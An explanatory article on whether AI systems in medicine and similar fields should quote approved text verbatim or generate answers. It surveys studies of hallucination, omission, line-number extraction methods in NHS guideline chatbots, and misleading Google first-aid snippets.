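# Quoting approved text or generating new answers: a safety choice for AI systems in medicine, law, finance and customer service

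## What it means for an AI system to quote or to rewrite

Many organisations now let an AI system answer questions that a nurse, a clerk or a call-centre worker used to answer. Most of them already have the answers in writing, such as a hospital's clinical guidelines, an airline's fare policy or a bank's file of standard replies. This is *approved text*, which a responsible person or body has checked and released for use. The *deployer*, the organisation that offers the AI system to users, has to decide what the system may do with that text. In *extractive answering*, the system returns only exact passages copied from the source. In *generative answering*, a language model writes new sentences, with or without a source.

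Copying appeals to deployers because an exact copy cannot contain a rewording error, which in medicine or law can change a dose or a deadline. But the copied sentence may be the wrong one for the question, may be quoted without its exception, or may be too hard for the reader to understand. Quoting is safer only where these failures happen less often, or do less harm, than the failures of rewriting.

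### Language models, retrieval and hallucination

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary and picks one. Developers set those probabilities by training the model on a very large amount of text, so it can write a fluent paragraph about a medicine without access to any document about that medicine.

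*Retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG) gives the model documents to work from. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025) breaks the process into four steps. The software cuts the documents into chunks, retrieves the chunks closest to the question, ranks those again by relevance to keep the best few, and passes them to the model, which writes the answer. An extractive system uses the same first three steps, but in the last it displays the chosen passage instead of having the model write an answer.

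RAG makes unsupported statements rarer but does not rule them out. Such statements are commonly called *hallucinations*. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of the field, distinguishes two kinds: text that conflicts with world knowledge and text that is unfaithful to the model's input. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) defines the difference formally, using R for the reference text and c for any claim in the answer.

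- The answer is unfaithful if R fails to support at least one c.
- The answer is factually incorrect if R contradicts at least one c, or if at least one c is a specific claim and is false.

*Faithfulness* means agreement between an answer and its source, so an answer that adds a true detail missing from R is unfaithful even though it is correct. A perfect restatement of an outdated guideline is faithful but wrong. The distinction also affects published error rates. Valjakka and colleagues tested automated graders on 900 answers that people had checked for factual correctness, and found that the graders mostly agreed better with the people when they were instructed to judge correctness rather than faithfulness. For a deployer with approved text, faithfulness is usually the right target, because the deployer has vouched only for the source.

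Sometimes no suitable passage exists. The system should then *abstain*, which means declining to answer or passing the question to a person.

### One leaflet passage, five forms of answer

Here is an invented passage from a medicine leaflet, with a dose, a condition that changes the dose, and a warning:

> Take 1 tablet twice a day. If you have kidney disease, take only 1 tablet a day. Do not take ibuprofen while you are taking this medicine. It may make your stomach bleed.

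The style follows the European Commission's *Guideline on the Readability of the Labelling and Package Leaflet* (2009), which advises drug companies to use short sentences and active verbs, and to put the instruction before the reason. Suppose a patient with kidney disease and a headache asks how much to take and whether ibuprofen is all right.

*The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum* (Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin, 2024) defines five forms that an answer can take, from a search engine's snippets to free composition. Each definition specifies a logical relation between u, a sentence of the answer, and Q, the set of source quotes cited for it. Q ⇒ u means that the sentence follows from the quotes, so it conveys no more than they do. Q ⇔ u means that each also follows from the other, so they convey the same information. The answers in the table are invented, like the leaflet.

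| Form | Relation | Answer to the patient |
|---|---|---|
| Extractive output | u = q: each unit of the answer is a single quote | Take 1 tablet twice a day. If you have kidney disease, take only 1 tablet a day. Do not take ibuprofen while you are taking this medicine: it may make your stomach bleed. |
| Quoted generation | Q ⇔ u, and every quote stands word for word inside u, in quotation marks | On the dose: "If you have kidney disease, take only 1 tablet a day." On ibuprofen: "Do not take ibuprofen while you are taking this medicine: it may make your stomach bleed." |
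| Paraphrased generation | Q ⇔ u | People with kidney disease should take a single tablet each day. Avoid ibuprofen for as long as you are on this medicine, because it can cause bleeding in the stomach. |
| Entailed generation | Q ⇒ u | Take 1 tablet a day, and do not take ibuprofen. |
| Abstractive generation | Q ⇒ the cited claims in u; u may also contain claims with no citation | Take 1 tablet a day, in the morning, and do not take ibuprofen. Paracetamol is safe for your headache. |

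With the extractive output, the patient has to work out which of two doses applies. The quoted answer identifies which dose applies, and its few unquoted words only join the quotations together. The definition of paraphrase is strict. "No more than one tablet a day" would not meet it, because that wording allows a day with no tablet.

The entailed answer is the shortest and probably the one most patients would want. It draws its conclusion from the patient's own statement about kidney disease and leaves out the reason for avoiding ibuprofen. Quotation works worst when the answer requires drawing a conclusion. For one test question, Worledge and colleagues asked whether the directors of two films came from the same country. The quoted answer gave only each director's nationality, while the entailed answer began with "No".

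Nothing in the leaflet supports the abstractive answer's remark about paracetamol. The remark may well be true for this patient, which would make the answer correct but unfaithful to the leaflet. "In the morning" is also an addition. Even the common labelling practice of changing "twice a day" to "one in the morning and one in the evening" adds information, because the leaflet doesn't specify times. By the strict definitions, that helpful rewrite is abstractive, so a deployer who permits only paraphrase or entailment has ruled it out.

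If the model itself writes the words between the quotation marks, they may not occur in the source. Signé, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *Guaranteeing Faithful Evidence Extraction in Speculative Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, report that the exact-extraction accuracy of existing mixed methods fell below 40% in technical domains. A system has a *verbatim guarantee* if its software enforces exact copying, so that the guarantee does not depend on the model copying correctly.

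### Four places where an answer can fail

Four things have to go right for the patient to end up with the right idea. Let s, e, w and u be their respective probabilities of success (u no longer denotes a sentence).

**The source (s).** The approved text may be wrong or out of date. Both a quotation and a faithful rewrite will then repeat the error, and checking the answer against the source cannot catch it.

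**The selection (e)** may be wrong because the system picks the wrong passage or leaves out something the reader needed. The sentence "Take 1 tablet twice a day" is copied exactly, but it gives the patient with kidney disease double the correct dose. A *selection error* like this one, which leaves out needed information, is an *omission*. The result is a *half-truth*, a statement that is literally accurate but misleading.

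*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) offers a usable test for part of this step. Passages are sufficient for a question if they contain what is needed for a definite, plausible answer. "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient for the question of which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. It becomes sufficient if the passages add that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille. The test deliberately ignores whether the passages are true, which keeps e separate from s. A deployer can also raise e by having the system abstain whenever the match is weak, but then more questions go unanswered.

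A summary can mislead even when every word is copied from its source. Zhang, Wan and Bansal (2022), in *Extractive is not Faithful*, had people check 1,600 summaries of 100 news articles. The summaries came from 16 extractive programs, which only copy text from the source. The checkers found at least one misleading feature in 30.3% of the summaries. One article described an expedition to clear rubbish from Mount Everest and mentioned in passing that more than 200 climbers had died trying to climb it. A program put "More than 200 climbers have died" directly before "to clean up the trash", wrongly suggesting that they had died in the cleanup.

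The most common fault, found in 15.4% of the summaries, was a word such as "he" or "that" whose referent had been left out. The same fault could occur with the leaflet. If a system showed only the part of the last sentence after the colon, "it may make your stomach bleed", under the name of the medicine, readers could think "it" meant the medicine rather than ibuprofen. The program with the fewest faults copied the first three sentences of each article. The two procedures that chose the sentences or fragments best matching a reference summary had the most. These were older programs working on news, so 30.3% is not an estimate of how often a current system would go wrong with a drug leaflet. The results do suggest that whole, unbroken passages are safer than sentences or fragments selected from them.

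Worledge and colleagues found only three faulty citations among 1,383 in quoted answers, all of them quotes taken out of context. In one case, a user asked about the right to property in India's constitution, and the system quoted "Right to property is legal right but not a Fundamental Right" from a web page. On that page, the sentence was part of an exam question, one of several statements for students to judge true or false. Three in 1,383 is a very low rate, but the measure only tests whether the source supports some claim in the sentence, so a dose quoted without its exception would pass. *Evaluating Aviation Safety Knowledge Extraction with SmolLM2* (2026) makes the same distinction for accident reports. Finding a quotation word for word in a report makes it traceable, but whether it supports the conclusion needs a separate assessment.

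**The wording (w).** A *wording error* is a statement that the model introduces when it rewrites the source and that the source does not support. For example, "Take only 1 tablet a day" might become the similar-sounding "take only 1 tablet at a time", which removes the daily limit. A verbatim guarantee rules out wording errors, so w = 1.

**The reader's understanding (u).** A correct answer fails if the reader takes it to mean something else. To check for this in medicine package leaflets, the European Commission describes a test in which at least 20 people, none of them doctors, nurses or pharmacists, look up points in the leaflet and explain them in their own words where appropriate. For each question, 90% must find the information and 90% of those must show that they understand it, which is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, or 16 people out of 20. An official leaflet can therefore pass even if almost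 one reader in five fails to find a given point or show that they understand it. *Instructions on the readability and simplicity testing of the package leaflet* (2026), from Croatia's medicines regulator HALMED, still refers companies to the Commission's guideline.

It is unclear how much rewriting improves understanding. *The impact of textual elements on the comprehensibility of drug label instructions*, a systematic review, includes a pilot trial in which 76 hospital patients received either standard labels or simplified ones that named the times of day. The trial found no significant difference overall, but patients who said they found instructions hard to understand scored better with the simplified labels, averaging 10.00 against 8.43.

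### Multiplying the steps

If the four steps are independent and all of them must succeed, the chance of a good outcome is their product:

P = s × e × w × u

The numbers in this example are invented and only show how the formula behaves. The approved text is right 99% of the time (s = 0.99), and the selection is adequate 90% of the time (e = 0.90), whether the system quotes or rewrites. Quotation has w = 1 and rewriting has w = 0.97. A lay reader has a 75% chance of understanding the quoted text and an 88% chance of understanding the rewrite. A professional has a 95% chance of understanding either.

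- Lay reader, quotation: 0.99 × 0.90 × 1 × 0.75 ≈ 0.67
- Lay reader, rewriting: 0.99 × 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.88 ≈ 0.76
- Professional, quotation: 0.99 × 0.90 × 1 × 0.95 ≈ 0.85
- Professional, rewriting: 0.99 × 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95 ≈ 0.82

The same system ought to rewrite for the patient and quote for the doctor. Sorting 1,000 questions by the step at which they first go wrong makes the reason visible (rounding leaves one row a unit over):

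| | Wrong source | Bad selection | Wording error | Misunderstanding | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lay reader, quotation | 10 | 99 | 0 | 223 | 668 |
| Lay reader, rewriting | 10 | 99 | 27 | 104 | 761 |
| Professional, quotation | 10 | 99 | 0 | 45 | 846 |
| Professional, rewriting | 10 | 99 | 27 | 43 | 821 |

Rewriting introduces 27 wording errors whether the reader is a layperson or a professional. It prevents 119 misunderstandings for lay readers but almost none for professionals. In every row, choosing which text to use causes more failures than wording does, and a guarantee to quote verbatim does not reduce those selection failures.

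The general condition takes one line of algebra. Quotation succeeds more often when

s × e × 1 × u(quote) > s × e × w(rewrite) × u(rewrite)

and since s and e are the same on both sides, they cancel:

u(quote) / u(rewrite) > w(rewrite)

For the lay reader the ratio is 0.75 / 0.88 ≈ 0.85, which is below 0.97, so rewriting is better. For the professional the ratio is 1, so quoting is better. If the two forms differ in how well they select, e no longer cancels and the left side becomes e(quote) × u(quote) / (e(rewrite) × u(rewrite)). That could favour either form, because a system that returns whole passages keeps the kidney exception next to the dose, while a model that writes its own answer can draw on several documents.

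Small changes to the inputs reverse the result. An understanding rate of 0.75 might be realistic for a guideline written by doctors for doctors. If the approved text were instead a leaflet that just met the European mark of 90% for understanding, quotation would score 0.99 × 0.90 × 0.90 ≈ 0.80 with the lay reader, above the rewrite's 0.76. A deployer who can revise the approved text and test it on readers may gain more from that than from any choice of model.

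The value of w varies at least as much. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of medical summaries, cites hallucination rates from 1.47% to 61.6%. Subtracting these rates from 1 gives a crude estimate of w between 0.384 and 0.985, and the lay reader's break-even point of 0.85 is well within that range. Writing a long clinical summary is also harder than writing a two-sentence answer about tablets, so a deployer would need to measure w on its own questions.

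Independence is the weakest of the assumptions. The product would still hold without it if each factor were the chance of success given that the earlier steps had succeeded. But taking e from one study and w from another does require independence, and the evidence is against it. Joren and colleagues found that Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, all since superseded, did well when the passages were sufficient but often gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining when they were not. A wording score from a test with poor retrieval will therefore understate how well the model would do with good passages. The leading models in that study also answered correctly in 35–62% of the cases with insufficient passages, so a failed step does not always lead to a failed answer, although the formula assumes it does. Understanding depends on the earlier steps as well. A reader can often see that a quoted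 passage is irrelevant, but the problem is harder to spot in a fluent answer built on the same passage. Worledge and colleagues also found that people needed longer to check reworded sentences than quoted ones.

The formula also gives every failure equal weight. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, a study of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 100 hospital visits, found hallucinations and omissions whose potential for harm was low on average. A low average can still include serious errors, such as a missing condition that doubles a dose. The lay reader's figures can be adjusted for severity by weighting the errors. Quotation leads to 223 misunderstandings, while rewriting leads to 104 misunderstandings and 27 wording errors. If a wording error does more than about 4.4 times the harm of a misunderstanding, quotation is less harmful for the lay reader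 too, even though it fails more often.

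## Hospital guidelines in the NHS: making a model quote exactly

In the worked example, quotation did better for professional readers, who understand a guideline about as well in its own words as in a model's. Hospital doctors are such readers, and much of the approved text they look up is local. In Britain's National Health Service (NHS), the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) publishes national guidelines. Hospitals write their own versions, which account for local bacteria when recommending antibiotics and list the colleagues to call for help. At University College London Hospital (UCLH), doctors search these documents as PDF files on an intranet. In *Clean & Clear*, Ive, Jozsa and colleagues (2025) built a chatbot that answers questions by quoting the documents exactly. Much of the same group has since compared several ways of doing this.

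### Asking, checking and looking up

The simplest method is to tell the model to copy sentences word for word. This makes exact copying likely but doesn't guarantee it, because the model still generates the quotation and may replace a word in the guideline with a more familiar one. The risk of a change grows with the length of the passage. As a hypothetical example, if a model copied each token correctly with probability 0.9999 and its errors were independent, a 150-token quotation would be exact with probability 0.9999^150 ≈ 0.985, so about one quotation in 67 would contain a change.

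Ordinary software can check the copy by *string matching*. It searches the source for the model's quotation and rejects the quotation if it isn't there. The software should first standardize spacing and line breaks, because converting a PDF to plain text often changes them. After a rejection, the system can ask the model again, display the closest passage in the source, or abstain.

String matching catches every altered word, but it can still accept a misleading quotation. The leaflet in the previous section contains the sentence "Do not take ibuprofen while you are taking this medicine." If a model quotes only "take ibuprofen while you are taking this medicine", the check accepts it because those words appear in the leaflet. The check is safer if it accepts only whole sentences.

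A third method takes the copying away from the model. Before the model sees the source, the software numbers its lines:

> 1: Take 1 tablet twice a day.
> 2: If you have kidney disease, take only 1 tablet a day.
> 3: Do not take ibuprofen while you are taking this medicine.

For the patient with kidney disease and a headache, the model returns the line numbers "2, 3". A program fetches those lines from the stored leaflet and displays them. If the model returns "7", the program rejects the answer because the leaflet has no such line. The system can guarantee verbatim quotation because it never displays text written by the model.

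The model can still return the wrong line number. The sample prompt printed in *Clean & Clear* contains an example. The question is about the definition of a hypertensive emergency, which is dangerously high blood pressure with organ damage. Line 0 of the sample guideline defines it, but the sample answer is "1". Line 1 defines hypertensive urgency, which is the same blood pressure without the damage. This may be only a misprint, but a deployed system that made the same mistake would display an accurate sentence about a less dangerous condition.

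The guarantee also covers only the stored text, which may differ from the document the hospital approved. Ive and colleagues converted the PDF files with character-recognition software and corrected the result by hand. If they missed a misread dose, the system would copy it exactly.

### Systems that look up their quotations

In 2024, Matt Yeung and colleagues at Invetech, a company that designs medical devices, described a look-up method called Deterministic Quoting. Their software gives each paragraph-sized chunk of the source a unique reference string, such as a document title with a section number. The model writes an answer that mixes commentary with quotations and puts a reference string before each quotation. The software then discards the model's wording of the quotation and uses the string to fetch the original chunk from a database. If the string matches no chunk, the quotation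 is invalid. Readers see the fetched text on a blue background and the model's commentary on white.

In a small test with GPT-4, the blue boxes contained no hallucinations, as the design ensures. Hallucinations in the commentary fell from 12% with a standard RAG system to 2%. The share of relevant quotations rose from 90% to 92%, but with 60 test cases that is a difference of one case. The test therefore gives little sign that the look-up made the selection of quotations better or worse.

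Kovács, Schmitt and Recski (2025), in *KR Labs at ArchEHR-QA 2025*, tried to limit the model's own words to a template. ArchEHR-QA is a competition in which systems answer clinicians' questions from a patient's hospital notes and cite the sentences they used. Their entry first selects the relevant sentences. A language model then drafts a template, such as a heading with a list of gaps beneath it, and the software fills the gaps with the selected sentences. The entry scored 42.0% overall, against 30.7% for the organisers' system, and found 57% of the sentences that human annotators considered essential.

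The competition limited answers to 75 words. When a filled template was longer, a model rewrote it, so the answer was no longer verbatim. Kovács and colleagues acknowledge that the template itself can also mislead. In their printed example, the heading "The emergency salvage repair was performed due to:" is followed by three exact sentences from the notes. The last one reports that the patient's surgical wound is healing well, so the answer wrongly presents the healing as a reason for the operation that caused the wound.

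The same developers' VerbatimRAG software displays only passages from the source. *ACL-Verbatim* (Recski, Tóth and colleagues, May 2026) applied it to more than 114,000 research papers on language technology. The paper's best extractor is a small model that labels each token of a retrieved passage as evidence or not evidence, without writing any text. The software then displays the stretches labelled as evidence.

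Recski and colleagues tested the extractor on 100 pairs of a query and a passage, in which researchers had marked the words that helped to answer the query. Its *precision*, the share of the selected words that the researchers had marked, was 65.4%. Its *recall*, the share of the marked words that it selected, was 45.4%. The harmonic mean of the two, called F1, was about 0.536, the highest in the test. The best system therefore returned exact words but missed more than half of the marked evidence. Some of the misses may be differences of opinion, since the researchers found it hard to agree on what was relevant.

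A large language model from Mistral, with a prompt that encouraged it to select whole paragraphs, reached a recall of 73%, but only 34% of what it selected was marked. Of the 100 passages, 53 contained nothing relevant. The small extractor selected nothing in 60 passages, while the Mistral model did so in only 35.

Developers can now use a commercial model with the look-up built in. According to Anthropic's *Citations*, the documentation for its Claude models, the software splits a document into sentences, the model returns pointers to them, and the software turns the pointers into quoted text. Anthropic guarantees that the pointers are valid. The programmer Simon Willison observed that this spares developers the complicated code that Deterministic Quoting required. The model still writes its own answer to go with the quotations, so a deployer who wants a purely extractive system has to display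 only the quoted text. Deployers can also divide the document into blocks themselves to keep a dose and its exception together. The feature cannot cite images, including scanned pages without extractable text.

### SafeLLM: four ways to extract an answer

Ive, Jozsa and colleagues (2026), in *SafeLLM*, compared extraction methods on three sets of questions. Clinicians wrote 96 questions, such as when to call intensive care for a patient with pancreatitis, about UCLH protocols for acute illness, which average 746 words. Another 50 questions concern cancer guidelines from Somerset NHS Foundation Trust, which average 3,153 words. The last 500 concern NICE guidelines, which average 5,224 words. The model GPT-4o mini generated these 500 questions, and human experts reviewed them.

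In every strategy, the model first picks one guideline from a list. The prompt tells it to choose the closest topic if none fits, so the system cannot abstain at this point. A doctor who asks about a condition without a guideline may get exact words about a different condition. The strategies differ in what happens next:

- **COPY:** the model writes out the relevant sentences, with an instruction to copy them exactly.
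- **LINES:** the model returns line numbers, and the software fetches the lines.
- **Junior:** the model drafts an answer from memory, as a junior doctor might. In a second step it reads the guideline and writes out the sentences that support, extend or correct the draft. Only those sentences form the answer.
- **Safety:** the model writes out the smallest set of sentences that answers the question. It labels each one as answering the question, adding required detail, or critical for safety.

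Only LINES is guaranteed to quote verbatim. The next table gives the results on the UCLH questions with GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Recall is now the share of the reference answer's words that also occur in the system's answer, and precision is the share of the system's words that also occur in the reference answer.

| Strategy | Amount the prompt asks for | Words per answer | Word recall | Word precision |
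|---|---|---|---|---|
| COPY | Minimum | 45 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| LINES | Maximum | 109 | 0.94 | 0.54 |
| Junior | Maximum | 118 | 0.87 | 0.42 |
| Safety | Smallest set | 45 | 0.80 | 0.74 |

The reference answers average 39 words. LINES recovers roughly 37 of them and COPY about 33, but LINES displays 64 more words. Word recall counts all words alike, so the four extra words recovered could be a condition that changes a dose or just words like "and" and "the". The gap is similar for medical terms alone, with recall of 0.95 for LINES and 0.85 for COPY. COPY has the better F1, at 0.77 against 0.63 for LINES. LINES is therefore the better choice only for a deployer who worries more about missing words than about unnecessary ones, which is reasonable for an emergency protocol.

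Three clinicians then rated the answers that LINES and Safety gave to the 96 UCLH questions:

| Completeness | LINES | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Just right | 62.5% | 51.0% |
| Minor omission | 8.3% | 18.8% |
| Major omission | 0% | 16.7% |
| Minor addition | 22.9% | 12.5% |
| Major addition | 6.2% | 1.0% |

One question was about how to treat pericarditis, an inflammation of the sac around the heart. The Safety answer gave the core treatment but left out the drug that protects the stomach and the follow-up with a cardiologist. The model had an explicit label for safety-critical sentences, but the requirement to select the smallest possible set of sentences seems to have outweighed it.

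With no major omissions in 96 answers, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 3.1% (3/n, assuming independent trials). The clinicians also rated four of the LINES answers as irrelevant. An irrelevant answer presumably lacks what the doctor needed, but none of the four was counted as a major omission. The completeness scale offered a choice between omissions and additions, so the raters may have recorded the unwanted text instead. If so, LINES left out what the doctor needed in about 4% of its answers.

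### Longer guidelines

The ranking changed when the model had to read a long document. On the full Somerset guidelines, Junior had the highest word recall at 0.64, with LINES at 0.57 and COPY at 0.53. All three scores are low, probably in part because clinicians wrote the Somerset reference answers in their own words. The UCLH reference answers are lines from the guidelines, which favours any system that returns such lines.

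Ive and colleagues used three other models for the full NICE guidelines. Junior found the most medical terms with all three, with a recall of 0.95 to 0.97, compared with 0.85 to 0.94 for LINES. When all words were counted, LINES still led with GPT-5 mini. However, its answers there averaged 441 words, compared with 28 for the reference answers, so a doctor would still have to do most of the searching.

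Ive and colleagues suggest that the draft helps in long documents because it guides the second step's search. The draft doesn't have to be right. In one UCLH example, the question was when it is safe to restore a normal heart rhythm in a patient with atrial fibrillation. The draft from memory gave a schedule with three time bands, but the guideline's rule is to consider the procedure if the abnormal rhythm began less than 48 hours ago and has no clear trigger. The second step found that rule, but it also copied unrequested material about other treatment.

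LINES did better against Junior when software first narrowed down the guideline. It ranked sections by their similarity to the question and passed only the best matches to the model, which cut the NICE text from about 5,000 words to about 835. LINES then found more medical terms than Junior with all three models. On Somerset, narrowing raised the word recall of LINES from 0.57 to 0.65, level with Junior.

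On NICE, however, narrowing also lowered LINES's recall of medical terms, from between 0.85 and 0.94 to about 0.72. The published word-level figures for the narrowed test duplicate those for the full guidelines, so only the medical-term figures can be compared. The most likely explanation for the drop is that the software had discarded sections containing part of the answer. LINES beat Junior after narrowing because Junior's recall fell even more. A hospital that adds a search step to make line selection easier should therefore measure what the search leaves out.

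### Line numbers or a longer answer?

LINES and COPY differ in their instructions as well as in their mechanism. The instruction in LINES is to select the maximum number of relevant lines and to include a line when in doubt, although the paper's main text describes the task as finding a minimal set. The instruction in COPY is to select the minimum. In the UCLH results, the two strategies with "maximum" in the prompt produced 109 and 118 words, while the two with instructions to select as little as possible produced 45 each. A longer selection will usually contain more of the reference answer, so the rise in recall from 0.83 to 0.94 does not by itself show that selecting by line number works better.

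A clean test would compare all four combinations of mechanism and instruction. *SafeLLM* includes two, and other results give a rough idea of the remaining two.

| | Asked for the minimum | Asked for the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Model writes out the text | COPY | Junior, which also uses a draft |
| Model returns line numbers | The 2025 pilot, with a different model and different questions | LINES |

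Junior was about as long as LINES but had lower recall and precision. This is some evidence in favour of line numbers, unless the draft caused Junior's lower scores.

*Clean & Clear* describes the 2025 pilot, a chatbot that used a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. Its prompt asked for only the minimum relevant lines. In the automatic test, the chatbot found every line that the clinicians had listed in their reference answers, with a precision of 0.43. But the researchers ran each question five times and pooled the results, which raises recall. Seven doctors then rated answers from single runs. On set questions about the guidelines, they found one major omission in 39 ratings and judged 82% of the answers satisfactory in completeness. So line numbers may produce fairly complete answers even when the prompt asks for few lines, though the pilot is too small and too different from *SafeLLM* to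 be conclusive. One possible reason is that the model can add a line by writing only its number, whereas a copying model has to write out the whole sentence.

*SafeLLM* also doesn't compare extraction with free rewriting, although its subtitle presents extraction as an alternative. None of its strategies has a model read the guideline and then answer in its own words. Junior writes its draft from memory, and the doctor never sees that draft. The automatic scores can't be used to tell how often COPY altered a sentence, because they compare the answers with reference answers and not with the guideline. The study therefore doesn't estimate how many wording errors line numbers prevent.

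The three clinicians who rated the answers had co-written the paper, and one of them had also helped to write the UCLH questions and reference answers. They judged the answers against the original guidelines without seeing the reference answers. LINES answers were more than twice as long as Safety answers, so a rater could often have guessed which was which. On the 12 questions that all three rated, they agreed unanimously on completeness in six cases and on relevance in three. Most disagreements were between neighbouring categories, such as "just right" and "minor addition". Independent raters might have arrived at somewhat different percentages, but the choice of raters alone is unlikely to explain a gap of 0 against 16 major omissions.

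The tests left out tables and flowcharts, which many guidelines use for doses and decisions. As a result, one LINES answer about when a patient with a kidney stone can safely go home listed the criteria but left out the size and position of the stone, which the guideline gives in a table. The raters called this a minor omission because the doctor could look it up. If the question had been about a dose that varies with body weight, all the information needed to answer it would have been in the missing table.

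A deployer can solve this problem manually. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026) encoded the tables, figures and boxes of four European heart guidelines by hand and checked each against the PDF. Together with the extracted prose, these made 627 records. A system could number such records and return them as it does lines of text.

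### Error rates when the model writes the text

Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) counted the errors in clinical notes that a model wrote for professionals. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, they had GPT-4 write 450 notes from transcripts of medical consultations, most of them mock primary care appointments. Fifty doctors helped check the notes, with two doctors for each note.

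- **Hallucinations:** 191 of the 12,999 sentences in the notes (1.47%) contained something that the transcript did not support. Of these, 84 could have affected the patient's diagnosis or treatment.
- **Omissions:** the notes left out 1,712 of the 49,590 sentences in the transcripts (3.45%) although they were clinically relevant. Of these, 286 were major.

Hallucinations were more likely than omissions to be major (44% against 17%), but omissions were so much more common that major omissions outnumbered major hallucinations by more than three to one. There was about one major hallucination for every five notes and two major omissions for every three. An extractive system would have prevented the hallucinations but could still have made all the omissions.

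The averages also include prompts that worked badly. With one of the best prompts, 25 notes contained two major hallucinations and no major omissions. Another prompt had the model list the facts in the transcript and then write the note from that list. Its 25 notes contained 25 major hallucinations, compared with four for an ordinary structured prompt. Asgari and colleagues worked for Tortus AI, which develops such software, so they had an interest in good results. The low rate of 1.47% also applies only to summaries, for which the model is given the whole conversation.

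More recent studies come closer to guideline questions. Vollmer, Schorn and colleagues (2026), in *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models*, put 50 questions about the German guideline on oral cancer to five models, with and without retrieval. *Propagating construction-time knowledge quality into medical question answering* (2026) includes a test of three models on 60 questions. *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review* covers 213 prescriptions, and *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* covers 1,469 pieces of advice to clinicians in African primary care. In a study by Masimov and colleagues, GPT-5.4 answered 160 questions about heart disease from memory. A second model then checked each claim against the guidelines, and GPT-5.4 rewrote the claims that failed.

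| Study | What the rate counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Vollmer and colleagues | Answers with a hallucination, with retrieval | 2–6%, depending on the model |
| *Propagating construction-time knowledge quality into medical question answering* | Conflicts with the guideline | 3.3–10.0%, depending on the model |
| *Propagating construction-time knowledge quality into medical question answering* | Omissions of required knowledge | 6.7–10.0%, depending on the model |
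| *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review* | Prescriptions with a hallucination in the review, with reference text | 4.7% |
| *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* | Responses with fabricated or inaccurate content | 3.4% |
| Masimov and colleagues | Final answers with a known error | 1.7% |

The lowest figure in the table, 1.7%, is too favourable because it covers only errors that the checking model flagged but failed to remove. A doctor reviewed 100 claims that the checking model had accepted and found that five were wrong. From this sample, Masimov and colleagues estimate that 3.2% of all accepted claims were wrong, or about 452 claims across 1,920 answers. If those claims stayed in the final answers, there was roughly one undetected error for every four answers. The sample is small, and the 95% interval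 runs from about one error per 20 answers to one per two answers.

The doctor found errors that were small changes to the guideline's content. Two answers gave a threshold for a fast heart rate as 175 beats per minute instead of 170. Another made a recommendation stronger than it was in the guideline. A reader would struggle to notice such errors, and a system that displayed the guideline's own line would not make them.

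The checking model also created new problems. At most 51% of the claims it flagged were real hallucinations, and 17 of the 49 genuine errors left in the final answers arose during correction. A string match is far more reliable because it only compares characters, while the checking model has to judge whether two differently worded statements agree.

Vollmer and colleagues found that retrieval lowered the share of answers with a hallucination from 42% to 4% on average, as judged by another language model. When they gave one of the models the correct section of the guideline directly, it produced no hallucinations in 50 answers. But the search step missed the right passage about 8% of the time (92% recall).

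No study here compares quotation with rewriting on the same questions, and the rates measure different things, so the inequality from the previous section can be applied only roughly. If rewriting introduces an error into 2–6% of answers, w lies between 0.94 and 0.98. Quotation then has the advantage only if its chance of selecting the right text and being understood is at least 94–98% as high as that of rewriting. If a line selector missed the needed line slightly more often than a rewriting system did, the whole benefit would be lost.

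A long answer could have the same effect if a hurried doctor overlooks the important sentence among 109 words. In the 2025 pilot, doctors took 90 seconds to find the answers to three questions by hand. Typing the questions and waiting for the chatbot took 34 seconds, not including the time to read the answers.

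## Google's first-aid snippets: exact words that mislead

In October 2021, Google answered a search about what to do after a seizure with a short list from a University of Utah health page. The list included holding the person down and putting something in the person's mouth. Both can injure someone who is having a seizure, and the Utah page had listed them as things not to do. Google's software had copied the items word for word but left out the heading above them, so the list gave the opposite of the page's advice.

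The list was a *featured snippet*, a passage that Google's software extracts from a web page and displays above the ordinary search results. Featured snippets are extractive answers, like the hospital systems' answers in the previous section. But the hospitals had approved the guidelines their doctors searched, whereas Google draws on web pages that nobody has approved for use in an emergency. A snippet can therefore be bad because the page is bad, because the software selected the passage badly, or both.

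The layout that caused the problem is common. AdventHealth's *How To Help Someone Having a Seizure*, a page from an American hospital group, introduces a list of mistakes with the words "you shouldn't", then lists bare actions such as "Administer CPR or mouth-to-mouth breathing". Software that copies the items without the introduction turns each warning into an instruction. The items also look like a good match for a question about what to do, because they are a list of actions.

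Incorrect statements in featured snippets lowered the accuracy of people's answers by about 30% in an experiment by Bink and colleagues, cited in *Is googling risky?* (2023). Some people hear a snippet without seeing the page. Google's help pages noted that snippets "are often spoken aloud by the Google Assistant", according to *Searching for Representation* (2021), an audit by Lurie and Mulligan. The same help pages set a special standard for snippets, under which medical ones should not contradict expert consensus. Google has systems to block snippets that break its rules, but users can report the ones that get through only after reading them.

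### Ten emergency searches and their source pages

One bad snippet doesn't show how often such mistakes happen. For *Dr. Google's Advice on First Aid* (2023), the doctors Birkun and Gautam ran ten Google searches in December 2022 and January 2023, with the United Kingdom as the search region. Each search combined "what to do" or "how to help" with bleeding, chest pain, choking, not breathing or seizure. From each search, they collected the featured snippet and up to ten answers in the "People also ask" box, which lists related questions and answers them with short passages from web pages.

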